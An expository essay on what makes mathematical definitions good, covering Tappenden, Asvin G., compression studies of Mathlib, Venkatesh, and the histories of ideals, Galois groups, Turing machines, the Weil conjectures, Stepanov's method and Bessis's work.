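Two whole numbers are equal modulo 7 if they leave the same remainder on division by 7. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 leave remainders 1, 4, 2, 2, 4 and 1, so 1, 2 and 4 are squares modulo 7, while 3, 5 and 6 are not. The law of quadratic reciprocity, which Euler conjectured from examples and Gauss first proved, relates whether an odd prime p is a square modulo another odd prime q to whether q is a square modulo p. The answers agree unless both primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4, in which case they are opposite. Quanta Magazine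 gives the example of 7 and 11. The number 11 is a square modulo 7 because it equals 4 there, but 7 is not a square modulo 11.

In 1798 Adrien-Marie Legendre introduced a symbol, written (a/p) although it is not a fraction. It equals 0 if p divides a. Otherwise it equals 1 if a is a square modulo p and −1 if it is not. With it, the law becomes a single equation:

(p/q) × (q/p) = (−1)^((p−1)(q−1)/4)

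For 7 and 11 the exponent is 6 × 10 / 4 = 15, which is odd, so the product is −1 and the two answers are opposite.

A sceptic would object that the equation is short only because Legendre moved all the cases into the definition of the symbol. Tappenden takes this objection seriously. One could define a predicate true of anything that is a milkshake or Saturn and call the result a "unified theory" of the two, but nobody would learn anything from it. Legendre's definition also joins separate cases, so it looks suspicious for the same reason.

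But the symbol obeys laws that are not part of its definition. For example, (m/p) × (n/p) always equals (mn/p). Neither 3 nor 5 is a square modulo 7, so (3/7) and (5/7) are both −1. Their product is 1, so 15 must be a square modulo 7. It is, because it leaves remainder 1, which is 1². According to CTNT's *Background on Quadratic Reciprocity* (2024), Gauss wrote "a R p" when a is a square modulo p and "a N p" when it is not. His notation records the same facts, but R and N are not numbers that can be multiplied.

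The separate cases are also unnecessary, because the symbol equals a raised to the power (p − 1)/2, modulo p, a result called Euler's criterion. When p = 7, the exponent is 3, so 2 gives 2³ = 8, which is 1 modulo 7, and 3 gives 3³ = 27, which is 6, or −1, modulo 7. The multiplication law then follows from (mn)ᵏ = mᵏnᵏ.

Tappenden's main evidence comes from later mathematics. Mathematicians looked for similar laws for cubes, fourth powers and higher powers. To find the law for fourth powers, Gauss had to extend the whole numbers to numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. In 1900 David Hilbert put the most general reciprocity law on his list of central problems. Emil Artin's solution in the 1920s covers squares, cubes and higher powers together, and centres on a function now called the Artin symbol. For squares, the Artin symbol is the Legendre symbol. Tappenden concludes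 that Legendre's symbol is natural, and that mathematicians had to discover this, because the form of the definition doesn't show it.

He raises the obvious objection that any function is a special case of some more general one. He answers that most such generalisations are uninteresting, while this one connects arithmetic with circle division, complex analysis and several kinds of algebra, and mathematicians of many backgrounds think it explains why reciprocity holds. The connections are theorems, but the claim that they explain something still rests on the mathematicians' judgement. That judgement took more than a century to form, and in 1798 anyone deciding whether to adopt the symbol had only weaker evidence, such as the multiplication law.

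Mathematicians sometimes replace a successful definition too. Under an alternative to the usual definition of a prime, p is prime if it divides b or c whenever it divides the product bc. The two definitions pick out the same primes among the ordinary whole numbers, but not among the numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are whole. There, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The number 2 meets the usual definition because its only divisors are ±1 and ±2, but it fails the alternative because it divides 6 without dividing either 1 + √−5 or 1 − √−5.

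Number theorists use "prime" for the property about products and "irreducible" for the usual one, because the most important facts about primes depend on the property about products. If 2 had that property here, 6 could not factorise in these two ways. Tappenden describes the change as an advance in knowledge, whether or not the word changed its meaning. If definitions were only abbreviations, two equivalent ones would be equally good, and his description would make no sense. Coumans and Consoli (2023), in *Definitions in practice*, also take the equivalent characterisations of many concepts as a sign that definitions do more than abbreviate.

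### Concepts as changes to a search

Asvin G.'s account starts with someone looking for a proof, so it can apply long before a concept has a history. He treats problem solving as a search through sequences of moves. A ten-step proof with a hundred choices at each step has 100¹⁰ possible sequences, far too many to try. In his theory, a concept is anything that reshapes this search.

An implicit concept changes which moves the solver tries first, but not which moves are available. A chess player who senses danger in a position examines some legal moves and ignores others. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, similarly used a neural network to estimate which legal moves were promising. An explicit concept adds moves. Once Descartes had given points coordinates, geometers could find where two curves meet by solving equations, a move not available in compass-and-straightedge geometry. Explicit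 concepts often become implicit. Euler had to work out the idea of degree to solve the Königsberg bridge problem, but students of graph theory now use it without thinking.

Asvin G. considers a concept good if it increases the information that a solver gains for a given amount of searching. Information here means a change in belief. If a calculation raises somebody's confidence in a conjecture from 50% to 95%, it was informative, even though its result was never in doubt mathematically. He names five properties that contribute to this. Uniform convergence, which he does not discuss, has all of them:

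| Property | Meaning | In uniform convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Information density | One step does the work of many | One bound on the remainders proves continuity at every point |
| Breadth | The concept helps with a family of problems | It applies to any series of continuous functions |
| Decomposability | It splits a hard problem into parts that one can check separately | The distance from s(x) to s(a) splits into three gaps |
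| Generativity | It opens questions that nobody could ask before | Which Fourier series converge uniformly? |
| Transfer | It reveals a shared structure in different fields | Functions behave like points in space, with the largest gap between two functions as their distance |

His own example of generativity and transfer is the formula that Lakatos's pupils argue about. Once people think of corners and edges as a graph, they can draw graphs on other surfaces. If the graph cuts the surface into simple patches, V − E + F is 2 on a sphere, 0 on a ring-shaped surface, and 2 − 2g on a surface with g holes. V − E + F therefore gives the number of holes, and this link between counting and shape helped to start algebraic topology.

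Asvin G. gives no way to measure the five properties or weigh them against each other, and he says the list is incomplete. His distinction between implicit and explicit concepts also depends on which moves one takes as basic. He argues that counting the areas with an odd number of bridges is impossible in the language of routes, which is true if the only available move is to try a route. But anyone who can already talk about bridges and areas can define "degree" explicitly in those terms. For them, the concept combines many old moves into one. The set N in Boolos's problem is a stronger case because it adds something that the first-order vocabulary cannot express.

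### Can one measure a concept by how much it compresses?

One way to measure a concept's worth is by how much it shortens everything else. The standard theoretical measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. Asvin G. objects that this length does not reflect how hard the program is to find, or what new questions a concept opens. Gauss noticed in tables of primes that, around a large number X, roughly one number in every log X is prime, which summarizes the tables very compactly. Bernhard Riemann later studied the primes through the zeta function, which adds up the terms 1/nˢ. Mathematicians could then ask where this function equals zero, a question that is very hard even to state in terms of counting primes.

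Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) give the strongest defence of compression in *Compression is all you need*. They argue that the mathematics people value is the small part of all formal mathematics that nested definitions, lemmas and theorems can compress. Their model is decimal notation. The number 999,999 takes 999,999 symbols if the only symbol is for 1, but 54 if there are also symbols for 10, 100 and so on up to 100,000, with nine of each kind. Arbitrary strings of letters are far harder to compress. The researchers proved that if the number of abbreviations of each length grows only polynomially, some strings shrink by no more than a constant factor.

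They then measured about 464,000 entries in Mathlib. The typical entry is between 50 and 120 tokens long, whether it rests on a few layers of earlier entries or on 300. If one replaces every reference with what it refers to, until only Lean's basic terms remain, the expanded length roughly doubles with each layer. The longest entry expands to about 10¹⁰⁴ terms. This pattern resembles decimal notation much more than arbitrary strings.

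It is weak evidence about the quality of any particular definition, though. The fifty pointless definitions x₁ to x₅₀ in the last section also double in length at every layer. One Mathlib entry of only seven tokens expands to 10⁴⁸ terms because it is an abbreviation that refers to something deep. Aksenov and colleagues acknowledge that such entries compress little by themselves, and call identifying the ones that matter a central problem. They found little compression when they counted only definitions, not lemmas or theorems, as abbreviations. But they credit some concepts with a lot of compression, including the filter, a general notion of "eventually" or "nearby" that lets a single theorem cover limits at a point, limits at infinity and one-sided limits.

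The researchers also propose scores for how interesting an entry is. One divides the length of the proof by the length of the statement, so a short statement with a long proof scores highly. They show that this score can be inflated using the theorem that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than k symbols, where k is a gigantic number with a short description. The statement stays short, but any proof must have at least about √k symbols. Few people would find thousands of such theorems interesting. To fix this, they suggest also rewarding entries that other high-scoring entries use, much as Google's PageRank algorithm ranks web pages by the links to them. This would capture some of what Asvin G. means by breadth, but only from uses already in the library. The researchers have not yet compared any of the scores with mathematicians' judgements.

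In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026), Michael Freedman, who co-authored the Mathlib study, and two colleagues nevertheless recommend that AI agents exploring mathematics look for compressible areas, which they consider the most likely to be fruitful and explainable.

Aryal measured compression inside single proofs. He removed all the intermediate claims from each proof, looked for repeated pieces, and calculated how much space one could save by proving each one once and naming it. Mathlib's proofs had achieved 73% of the possible saving, and those by OpenAI's models 31%. Part of the difference comes from automated tactics, commands that generate pieces of proof which no author can name. Excluding proofs that use these tactics, the figures are 86% and 55%.

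Aryal's method counts only exact repeats, so it leaves out the space saved by applying one general lemma to many different cases, which is how mathematicians usually use lemmas. He also found that Mathlib proofs which reuse an intermediate claim of the form "if A, then B" contain less repetition than proofs whose reused claims are all simpler. He suggests that people state such claims more for abstraction than to save space. If so, compression only partly explains why people form general notions, even in the one setting where somebody has measured it closely.

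### Better for whom?

Huntington thought that people choose their questions and axioms as much as they choose which combinations of symbols to name. Venkatesh agrees that people choose their concepts, and argues that they choose ones that suit human minds. One example is a problem that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved: find all positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for every large n. Venkatesh worked modulo a prime, as number theorists do by reflex, because most of school algebra still holds there. AlphaProof worked modulo ab + 1, which is usually not prime, so division can fail. Modulo 6, for example, 2 × 2 and 2 × 5 both give 4, so one can't cancel the 2. This makes people uncomfortable, but there is no particular reason it should bother a program.

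The available computing power also affects which definitions people prefer. In the theory of elliptic functions, modern textbooks build everything on one function, called j. Heinrich Weber, who worked by hand in the nineteenth century, often preferred three less elegant functions. Venkatesh compares their values at √−11. Weber's value is a solution of x³ − 2x² + 2x − 2 = 0. The corresponding equation for j is

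x³ − 1,122,662,608x² + 270,413,882,112x − 653,249,011,576,832 = 0.

The difference mattered a great deal when people calculated by hand, but it matters little with a modern computer. Weber's explicit style was already out of fashion by 1952, when Kurt Heegner, a high-school teacher, used Weber's functions to settle Gauss's question of which number systems built from the square root of a negative number have unique factorisation. Mathematicians disregarded his proof until after his death. Venkatesh thinks the unfashionable style may have been one reason, along with flaws in Weber's work and Heegner's position as an outsider.

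Different communities can also settle on different concepts for the same subject. Pure mathematicians teach linear algebra in terms of abstract spaces and the transformations between them, while numerical analysts teach it in terms of matrices. Numerical analysts compute the eigenvalues of a matrix with the QR algorithm, which writes the matrix as a product of two simpler ones, Q and R, multiplies them in the opposite order, and repeats the process on the result. Venkatesh considers the algorithm a remarkable piece of pure mathematics, but few of the pure mathematicians he asked knew it. Repeatedly swapping Q and R makes little sense in the language of abstract spaces.

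So part of a concept's worth depends on who is using it. Asvin G. suggests that human mathematics is full of concepts because people are bad at long calculations, and that a reasoner with more computing power might get by with fewer. Proofs of the four-colour theorem are near the limit of what people will accept. The 1976 proof left a computer to check 1,482 configurations, and a simpler one from 1997 still left 633. Venkatesh helped to build an elaborate theory to determine whether a single number was positive or negative. He likes the theory, but says nobody would have built it if a machine could have found the sign.

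Other parts of what makes a definition good do not depend on who uses it. The Legendre symbol is provably a case of the Artin symbol, whether or not anyone cares about that fact. Some concepts also remain necessary regardless of computing power. No matter how fast a reasoner is, it needs the set N or something equally strong to prove Boolos's conclusion.

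## How did mathematicians arrive at their most important concepts?

Ernst Kummer, Évariste Galois, Alan Turing and André Weil each worked on a question that nobody could answer with the concepts then available. Kummer needed factors that his number system did not contain, and Turing had to explain exactly what a calculation is. The concepts they created are now part of a mathematician's basic education, though some took decades to become standard.

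### Ideals

Ordinary whole numbers factorise into primes in only one way, but in the last section 6 had two factorisations among the numbers a + b√−5, namely 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5).

In the 1840s this kind of failure hindered work on ordinary whole numbers. One way to try to prove Fermat's claim for an odd prime exponent n uses a complex number ζ, other than 1, whose nth power is 1. This number lets xⁿ + yⁿ be split into the n factors x + y, x + ζy, x + ζ²y and so on. Their product is zⁿ, so if they have nothing in common and factorisation is unique, each must be an nth power, apart from a factor that divides 1. Gabriel Lamé presented a proof along these lines in Paris in March 1847, and Joseph Liouville at once asked why factorisation should be unique. Kummer wrote to Liouville that it is not. According to *Dedekind's 1871 version of the theory of ideals*, Kummer had noticed in 1844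 that unique factorisation fails when n is 23.

Kummer supplied the missing factors. An analogy with whole numbers shows how this helps. Suppose people knew only the numbers 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on, which leave remainder 1 on division by 4. They could not split 9, 21 or 49 into smaller factors, yet they would find that 441 equals both 9 × 49 and 21 × 21. Someone who knew about 3 and 7 could explain this, because both products group the same factors, 3 × 3 × 7 × 7, in different ways.

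Kummer could not write his missing factors as numbers in the system, so he gave tests for divisibility by them. He worked with numbers built from ζ, but Richard Dedekind later gave an example with numbers of the form a + b√−5. One such test there is whether a + b is even. The numbers 2, 1 + √−5 and 1 − √−5 pass, and 3 fails. The test behaves like divisibility by a prime, since a product passes only if one of its factors does. Kummer compared his "ideal" factors to fluorine, which chemists of the time knew only from its compounds.

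In 1871 Dedekind replaced each test with the set of numbers that pass it. An ideal is a non-empty set of numbers in the system that contains the sum of any two of its members and the product of any member with any number in the system. For example, the multiples of a number n form an ideal, written (n). The product of two ideals consists of all products of a member of one with a member of the other, and all sums of such products.

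Let P be the set of numbers that pass the test above, which are exactly the numbers of the form 2x + (1 + √−5)y. P is not the set of multiples of any one number. Such a number would divide both 2 and 1 + √−5, and only 1 and −1 do that, but they fail the test. Let Q be the set of numbers 3x + (1 + √−5)y, and Q′ the set of numbers 3x + (1 − √−5)y. Then:

| Product of ideals | Result |
|---|---|
| P × P | (2) |
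| Q × Q′ | (3) |
| P × Q | (1 + √−5) |
| P × Q′ | (1 − √−5) |

The first row of the table follows from multiplying the generators of P, which are 2 and 1 + √−5, by themselves and each other. The products are 4, 2 + 2√−5 and −4 + 2√−5, all multiples of 2. Subtracting the third and then the first from the second leaves 2, so P × P consists of exactly the multiples of 2. The table shows that both factorisations of 6 are groupings of the same factors, P × P × Q × Q′, as with 441. Dedekind proved that in every system of this kind, each ideal other than (0) and (1) is a product of prime ideals in only one way.

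Kummer used his ideal factors to prove Fermat's claim for every odd prime exponent below 100 except 37, 59 and 67, but his larger aim was to extend quadratic reciprocity to higher powers. Historians disagree about where he got the idea for these factors. *Jacobi and Kummer's Ideal Numbers* traces it to methods that Carl Jacobi taught in his lectures of 1836–37. Chemla (2023), in *Fragments of a History of the Concept of Ideal*, argues that Kummer took it from geometry, where Jean-Victor Poncelet had introduced "ideal" elements, such as the chord that a circle shares with a line that misses it, so that one theorem could cover several cases. Both accounts could be true, since Kummer could have taken his calculations from Jacobi and his confidence in using missing objects from Poncelet.

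Leopold Kronecker solved the same problem differently. As *Es steht alles schon bei Dedekind* explains, his "divisors" were computational, while Dedekind's ideals were sets. Kronecker distrusted infinite sets, and the two men's methods competed for years. Dedekind kept revising his theory until 1894. David Hilbert based his influential 1897 survey of the subject on ideals, and in 1921 Emmy Noether extended them far beyond number theory.

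### Galois's groups

The formulas for solving equations of degree 2, 3 and 4 use only arithmetic and radicals (square roots, cube roots and so on). In the 1820s Abel proved that no such formula covers every equation of degree 5. Some of these equations, such as x⁵ = 2, can still be solved with radicals, while others, such as x⁵ − 4x + 2 = 0, cannot, and nobody at the time had a general way to tell them apart.

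Galois arrived at the concept of a group by studying how the solutions of an equation can change places. For example, x⁴ − 5x² + 6 = 0 has the solutions √2, −√2, √3 and −√3. If we call them r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄, they satisfy relations with rational coefficients, including r₁ + r₂ = 0 and r₁² = 2. Of the 24 ways to rearrange the four solutions, only four keep every such relation true: swapping r₁ with r₂, swapping r₃ with r₄, doing both, and doing nothing. Performing one of these after another always gives one of the four. Galois called a collection of rearrangements with this property a group.

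Allowing more numbers in the relations can shrink the group. Once √2 is allowed, "r₁ = √2" is also a relation, so r₁ can no longer swap with r₂ and only two rearrangements remain. Adding √3 leaves only the rearrangement that changes nothing, and we can then express every solution using the numbers we have added.

Galois worked out how much the group can shrink when we add a radical. Suppose p is prime and we already have the pth roots of 1. Adding a pth root of some number either leaves the group unchanged or reduces it to a normal subgroup with 1/p as many members. (A subgroup is normal if doing any rearrangement g in the group, then one in the subgroup, then undoing g always gives a member of the subgroup.) An equation is solvable by radicals exactly when such steps can reduce its group to one member. The group of x⁵ = 2 has 20 members and can shrink to 10, 5 and 1. The group of x⁵ − 4x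 + 2 = 0 contains all 120 rearrangements of its five roots. One step reduces it to 60 members, but the only normal subgroups of that smaller group are itself and the subgroup with one member, so it can't shrink further.

Siméon-Denis Poisson and Sylvestre Lacroix refereed Galois's paper for the Paris Academy in 1831 and could not follow the proof. They also objected that the criterion in one of his main results concerned the unknown solutions, when they had expected a condition that one could check on the coefficients. Galois had answered a different question from the one they had in mind. He died after a duel in 1832, aged 20. According to Lützen (1990), in *Galois Theory*, Galois wrote in his last letter that he hoped others would find it profitable to "sort out this mess", and Liouville did so.

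Liouville published Galois's two main papers in 1846. Ehrhardt (2010), in *The Posthumous Birth of Évariste Galois (1811-1832)*, found that publishing them had already come up in 1843, during a dispute between Liouville and another academician, Guglielmo Libri. She argues that the quarrel alone doesn't explain the rediscovery of Galois's work, because mathematicians were also redefining algebra at the time.

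Brunk reports in *The development of Galois theory* that early commentators such as Enrico Betti and Joseph Serret still wanted a way to compute the solutions of equations, and that Camille Jordan, whose treatise came out in 1870, was the first to take the theory in an abstract direction. Brechenmacher adds in *Self-portraits with Évariste Galois (and the shadow of Camille Jordan)* that for most of the nineteenth century the subject involved elliptic functions, and so complex analysis, rather than a separate theory of groups. Brunk also points out that Galois's proofs were insufficient and his terminology unsuitable, so part of the delay in taking up his ideas was reasonable.

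### Turing's machine

In 1928 Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any given statement of first-order logic is valid. Finding such a procedure would settle the question, but proving that none exists requires first defining what counts as a procedure, because the proof must rule out all of them.

Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) defines it by analysing a person who calculates on squared paper. The person can reliably tell apart only finitely many symbols, sees only a limited number of squares at once and has only finitely many states of mind. The current state and the visible symbols determine the next step. Turing argued that nothing essential changes if the paper becomes a tape and the person looks at one square at a time. A table can then describe the whole calculation. This one adds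 1 to a number written in binary, starting from its last digit:

| State | Symbol seen | Write | Then |
|---|---|---|---|
| carry | 1 | 0 | move left, stay in "carry" |
| carry | 0 | 1 | stop |
| carry | blank | 1 | stop |

It turns 1011, which is eleven, into 1100, which is twelve.

A table is a finite text, so one machine can work on the table of another. Suppose a machine H could tell whether any machine stops on any given input. We could then build a machine D that receives a table, uses H to find out whether that machine stops when given its own table, and does the opposite. Given its own table, D would stop if and only if it doesn't stop, so H can't exist. Turing's original proof used a closely related question about machines that print digits forever. He then showed how to use first-order logic to state what a machine will print. A procedure that solved Hilbert and Ackermann's problem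 would therefore also solve problems that no machine can solve.

Alonzo Church had reached the same conclusion slightly earlier in 1936, using a different definition. He proposed that the functions people can calculate by following rules are exactly those definable in the lambda calculus, a notation he had invented. Church reported in a 1935 letter to his student Stephen Kleene that Gödel had called this proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Gödel had also proposed a definition, the general recursive functions, but was not sure that it covered every possible procedure. Church and Kleene then proved that the two definitions pick out the same functions. Gödel still had doubts, since both definitions could omit the same calculable functions. He later wrote that only Turing's paper had completely convinced him.

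Gödel had suggested that Church start from generally accepted properties of calculation and see what followed. Turing came close to this. The limits he placed on symbols and states of mind give a reason why a machine can imitate every step a person takes, whereas Church could mainly point out that nobody had found a counterexample.

Turing's definition of calculation can be eliminated like any other explicit definition, and adding it yields no new theorems in the old vocabulary. Neither fact helps to decide whether the definition is right. The claim that it is right is not a theorem, because "calculating by following rules" is an informal notion. Turing wrote that all arguments for it must be "appeals to intuition". Gödel later objected to one of Turing's premises, arguing that the human mind keeps developing and might not be limited to finitely many states.

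Emil Post independently devised almost the same machine as Turing in 1936. Church reviewed Turing's paper the next year and conceded that its definition of computability had the advantage of being evidently right. Logicians accepted the definition quickly because it was exactly what they already wanted.

### The Weil conjectures

Arithmetic modulo a prime p gives a number system with p elements in which one can divide by anything except 0. Such a system is called a finite field, and there are also finite fields with p² elements, p³ elements, and so on for every higher power of p. Trying every value of x shows that the equation y² = x³ + x + 1 has eight solutions modulo 5. Geometers add one point at infinity, which makes nine.

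In the 1930s Helmut Hasse proved that for any curve of this type over a field with q elements, two complex numbers α and β determine the count over all the larger fields. Over the field with qⁿ elements, the curve has qⁿ + 1 − αⁿ − βⁿ points, and α and β both have absolute value √q. In the example, α and β are (−3 ± √−11)/2. Their sum is −3, so the formula gives 5 + 1 + 3 = 9 points over the field with 5 elements. Their squares add up to −1, so the curve has 25 + 1 + 1 = 27 points over the field with 25 elements.

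The claim that α and β have absolute value √q is a version of the Riemann hypothesis. Riemann conjectured that all the zeros of his zeta function, apart from some obvious ones, have real part 1/2. A curve over a finite field has its own zeta function, built from its points much as Riemann's is built from the primes. Its zeros have real part 1/2 exactly when α and β have this absolute value.

Weil wanted to prove this for every curve. A curve of genus g, which over the complex numbers looks like a surface with g holes, has 2g such numbers. If each has absolute value √q, the number N of points differs from q + 1 by at most 2g√q. *The Riemann Hypothesis over Finite Fields* (Milne, 2015) describes how Weil announced a proof in April 1940 in a three-page note, which he wrote in a French military prison with little access to the literature. The note depended on a lemma he had not proved.

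By 1941 he had a different proof. A point has coordinates in the field with q elements exactly when raising each coordinate to the power q leaves it unchanged. Weil therefore considered the surface of all pairs of points on the curve. On it, he drew one curve of pairs (A, A) and another of pairs (A, A′), where A′ comes from A by taking qth powers. The two meet N times. For complex curves, Guido Castelnuovo had proved an inequality in 1906 which, applied to this picture, gives

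2g·m² − 2(N − q − 1)·mn + 2gq·n² ≥ 0

for all whole numbers m and n. An expression of this form can only stay non-negative if (N − q − 1)² ≤ 4g²q, which is the required bound.

Castelnuovo's geometry relied on complex numbers, so to use it over finite fields Weil had to rebuild the foundations of algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. He published the new foundations in 1946 and the complete proof in 1948. One of his innovations was the "abstract variety", a shape assembled from overlapping pieces instead of sitting inside a space given in advance. The idea came to him in 1941 on the way to a colleague's office in Princeton, after he had failed to fit a particular shape into such a space.

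In 1949 Weil conjectured that something similar holds in every dimension. Baez (2019) explains the conjectures in *The Riemann Hypothesis (Part 3)*. The number of points on a smooth d-dimensional shape over the field with qⁿ elements is a sum of terms ±αⁿ, which fall into groups numbered from 0 to 2d. Each α in group k has absolute value q to the power k/2. The number of terms in group k equals the number of k-dimensional holes, suitably counted, in the shape that the same equations define over the complex numbers. Weil presented the conjectures so casually that, according to Milne, one reviewer took the paper for an exposition of known results.

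Topologists already had a formula that counts the points a map leaves fixed from how the map acts on holes. The points Weil wanted to count are the fixed points of the qth-power map, so the formula would explain most of his conjectures if it applied. But a shape over a finite field seems to have no holes, because there is no useful notion of distance or continuous movement, so mathematicians needed a definition of "hole" that used only algebra.

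Alexander Grothendieck and his collaborators developed schemes, which attach a space to any commutative ring (a system with addition, subtraction and multiplication in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter). The points of the space are the ring's prime ideals. The integers, for example, become a geometric object with one point for each prime number and one for the ideal (0). A single shape can also include the same equations over both the complex numbers and finite fields.

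Étale cohomology detects holes in a space. For example, the non-zero complex numbers have a hole at 0. Ordinary topology detects it by covering the space with small overlapping patches. In algebraic geometry, the available patches are the whole space with finitely many points removed, which are too large to help. However, the map that sends z to z² wraps the space around the hole twice, and z³ wraps it three times. Such maps exist because of the hole, and algebra alone is enough to define them. Jean-Pierre Serre used coverings of this kind in a 1958 seminar, and Grothendieck told him at the end that they would give the theory needed for Weil's conjectures in all dimensions. Grothendieck's contribution was to see that the patches in a covering don't have to be subsets of the space.

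Grothendieck then made little progress for several years. Milne quotes Michael Artin's recollection that he asked Grothendieck in 1961 for permission to think about the problem, and that Grothendieck did not work on it until Artin had proved the first theorem. Mathematicians used the finished theory to prove every part of the conjectures except the one about the size of the numbers α, the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis. Bernard Dwork had surprised mathematicians in 1959 by proving one of the other parts without any theory of holes.

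Grothendieck hoped to obtain the last part from more general statements, his "standard conjectures", which he could not prove. Pierre Deligne instead found a proof in 1973 by combining étale cohomology with a trick that Robert Rankin had used in 1939 on a problem in number theory. In the basic case, he placed a d-dimensional shape in a family of similar shapes and multiplied together functions that record the numbers α for every member of the family. Raising these numbers to an even power 2m made the coefficients of the product non-negative. An old theorem of Edmund Landau then bounds each factor if one knows where the whole product becomes infinite, and Grothendieck's theory gave that information. The result was that |α|²ᵐ is at most q to the power md + 1. Taking the 2mth root gives

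|α| ≤ q^(d/2 + 1/(2m)).

This holds for every m, so |α| is at most q to the power d/2. Since qᵈ/α is also one of the numbers, the same bound applies to it, so |α| is exactly q to the power d/2.

In a conversation that Milne transcribed, Gowers asked Deligne whether knowing both subjects had been just good luck, and Deligne emphatically agreed. But Deligne relied on Grothendieck's concepts throughout. Grothendieck compared his approach to soaking a nut until it opens under the pressure of a hand. Will Sawin, replying to Baez, argued that Deligne had cracked a nut that was only very slightly unripe, and that his proof completely vindicated the theory.

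### Stepanov's proof for curves

In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved Weil's result for some curves using almost none of this theory. Take an equation y² = f(x) modulo p, where f is a polynomial of odd degree d. A value of x gives two solutions if f(x) is a non-zero square, so we need to show that this happens for about half of the p values. Let g(x) be f(x) raised to the power (p − 1)/2. By Euler's criterion, f(x) is a non-zero square exactly when g(x) = 1. Call such values of x good.

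A polynomial of degree D has at most D roots. If every root is repeated M times, as in (x − 1)³(x − 2)³ with M = 3, there are at most D/M distinct roots. The polynomial g(x) − 1 is zero at every good value, but its degree is d(p − 1)/2. When d = 3, this allows more than p roots, so the bound is useless. Stepanov instead looked for a polynomial R with a zero of high order M, about √p, at every good value and a degree only slightly more than Mp/2.

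He built R from terms of the form r(x)·xʲᵖ and s(x)·g(x)·xʲᵖ, where j runs from 0 to about M/2. The polynomials r and s can differ from term to term and have degree less than about p/2. Their coefficients are the unknowns. R is zero to order M at a point if R and its first M − 1 derivatives are all zero there.

Arithmetic modulo p reduces the number of conditions this requires. The derivative of xʲᵖ has the factor jp, which is 0 modulo p, so xʲᵖ behaves like a constant. Differentiating g multiplies it by a fraction with f in the denominator, and giving R an extra factor of fᴹ clears these fractions. At a good value, xᵖ = x and g(x) = 1, so each derivative agrees there with a polynomial whose degree is only a little more than p/2, however large the degree of R. Stepanov required all M of these polynomials to be identically zero, which gives about M × p/2 linear equations. With slightly more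 than M/2 values of j, there are more unknowns than equations, so a solution exists in which the coefficients are not all zero.

Because d is odd, the pieces of R have different degrees and can't cancel, so R is not identically zero. Dividing the degree of R by M shows that there are at most p/2 plus a constant multiple of √p good values. The same argument with g(x) = −1 gives the same upper bound for non-squares. The two kinds together make up nearly all the p values, so neither can have far fewer than p/2 values, and the equation has p solutions with an error of at most a constant multiple of √p.

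A rough constant is enough if the bound holds over every larger field, because any α larger than √q would eventually push the count outside the bound. Enrico Bombieri extended the argument to all curves in 1973. Schoof (2003) summarises the principle: a function on a curve has as many zeros as poles, so if it is zero to order m at each of N points and has at most B poles, then mN is at most B. The Riemann–Roch theorem guarantees that suitable functions exist. *Two approaches to RH for curves* lists this proof and Weil's two as the "elementary" ones, meaning that they don't use a cohomology theory.

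Stepanov had the advantage of knowing the result was true, since Weil had proved it two decades earlier. Stepanov's method also proves less. Serre wrote to Milne in 2015 that none of the elementary proofs shows that certain relatives of the zeta function, called Artin L-functions, are polynomials, and that the only way to prove this is through étale cohomology or something equivalent. According to *Algebraic combinatorial geometry* (2013), Weil's proof gives much more precise information about curves, but Stepanov's method can sometimes handle high-degree equations that are out of reach of the Riemann hypothesis for curves. Mathematicians are still extending the method, for example to sumset problems in *Stepanov's method and uniform sumset estimates in arbitrary finite fields* (2026).

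### Bessis's Definition 9.3

Bessis's account of his own work shows how a concept can turn out to exist already in another subject. He studied braids, which can be pictured as strings that cross over and under each other. Braids form a group when they are combined by joining them end to end. In the 1960s Frank Garside had shown how to put every braid into a standard form using a single braid, Δ, which twists all the strings through half a turn. Some other braids are also fractions of a full twist, and Bessis wanted to know whether each of them could be used in place of Δ.

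In *Garside categories, periodic loops and cyclic sets*, Bessis answers "Almost!" to a question that he thought was in the wrong language, because it was restricted to groups. One can combine any two elements of a group, but the elements of a category are arrows between objects, and one can combine two arrows only if the second starts where the first ends. Definition 9.3 introduces the m-divided category, whose objects are all the ways of writing Δ as a product of m factors, f₁f₂…fₘ. Moving the first factor to the end, with a small adjustment, gives another such product. Doing this m times has the same effect as the symmetry that Δ already provided, so the new category has an mth root of that symmetry. Despite this extra symmetry, the old and new categories are equivalent once one adds inverses for all the arrows.

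This definition helped Bessis prove the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups, the result that established his reputation. The conjecture states, roughly, that if one removes all the mirrors of a finite group of reflections from a complex space, loops are enough to detect all the holes in what is left.

While tidying up the definition, Bessis discovered that it was essentially equivalent to a construction by Marcel Bökstedt, Wu-Chung Hsiang and Ib Madsen in algebraic K-theory, a subject he had thought was entirely separate. He calls this discovery the high point of his career, and doubts that originality is the right question to ask. In the paper, he uses one of their results to prove that his category is equivalent to the one he started from. The preprint's language later appeared in a 700-page book.

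### How far the histories agree

Each of these concepts began with a specific problem, but the problem did not determine the concept. Kummer's difficulty led to both Dedekind's ideals and Kronecker's divisors. Hilbert and Ackermann's question led to three definitions of calculation that looked different but defined the same functions. For étale cohomology, the problem came closer to determining the concept, because the topologists' formula gave a list of properties that the missing theory should have. But Serre had shown Grothendieck that no such theory could use ordinary rational numbers as coefficients.

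The time to acceptance varied greatly:

| Concept | First version | A sign of acceptance | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideals | Kummer, 1847 | Hilbert's survey, 1897 | 50 |
| Galois's groups | Paper for the Paris Academy, 1831 | Jordan's treatise, 1870 | 39 |
| Turing's machine | 1936 | Church's review, 1937 | 1 |

The difference in reception came from what readers wanted and how the work was presented, not from the quality of the ideas. Logicians in 1936 had the same question as Turing, while Galois's referees wanted a test on an equation's coefficients and received a theory of symmetry. Galois also left gaps that others had to fill.

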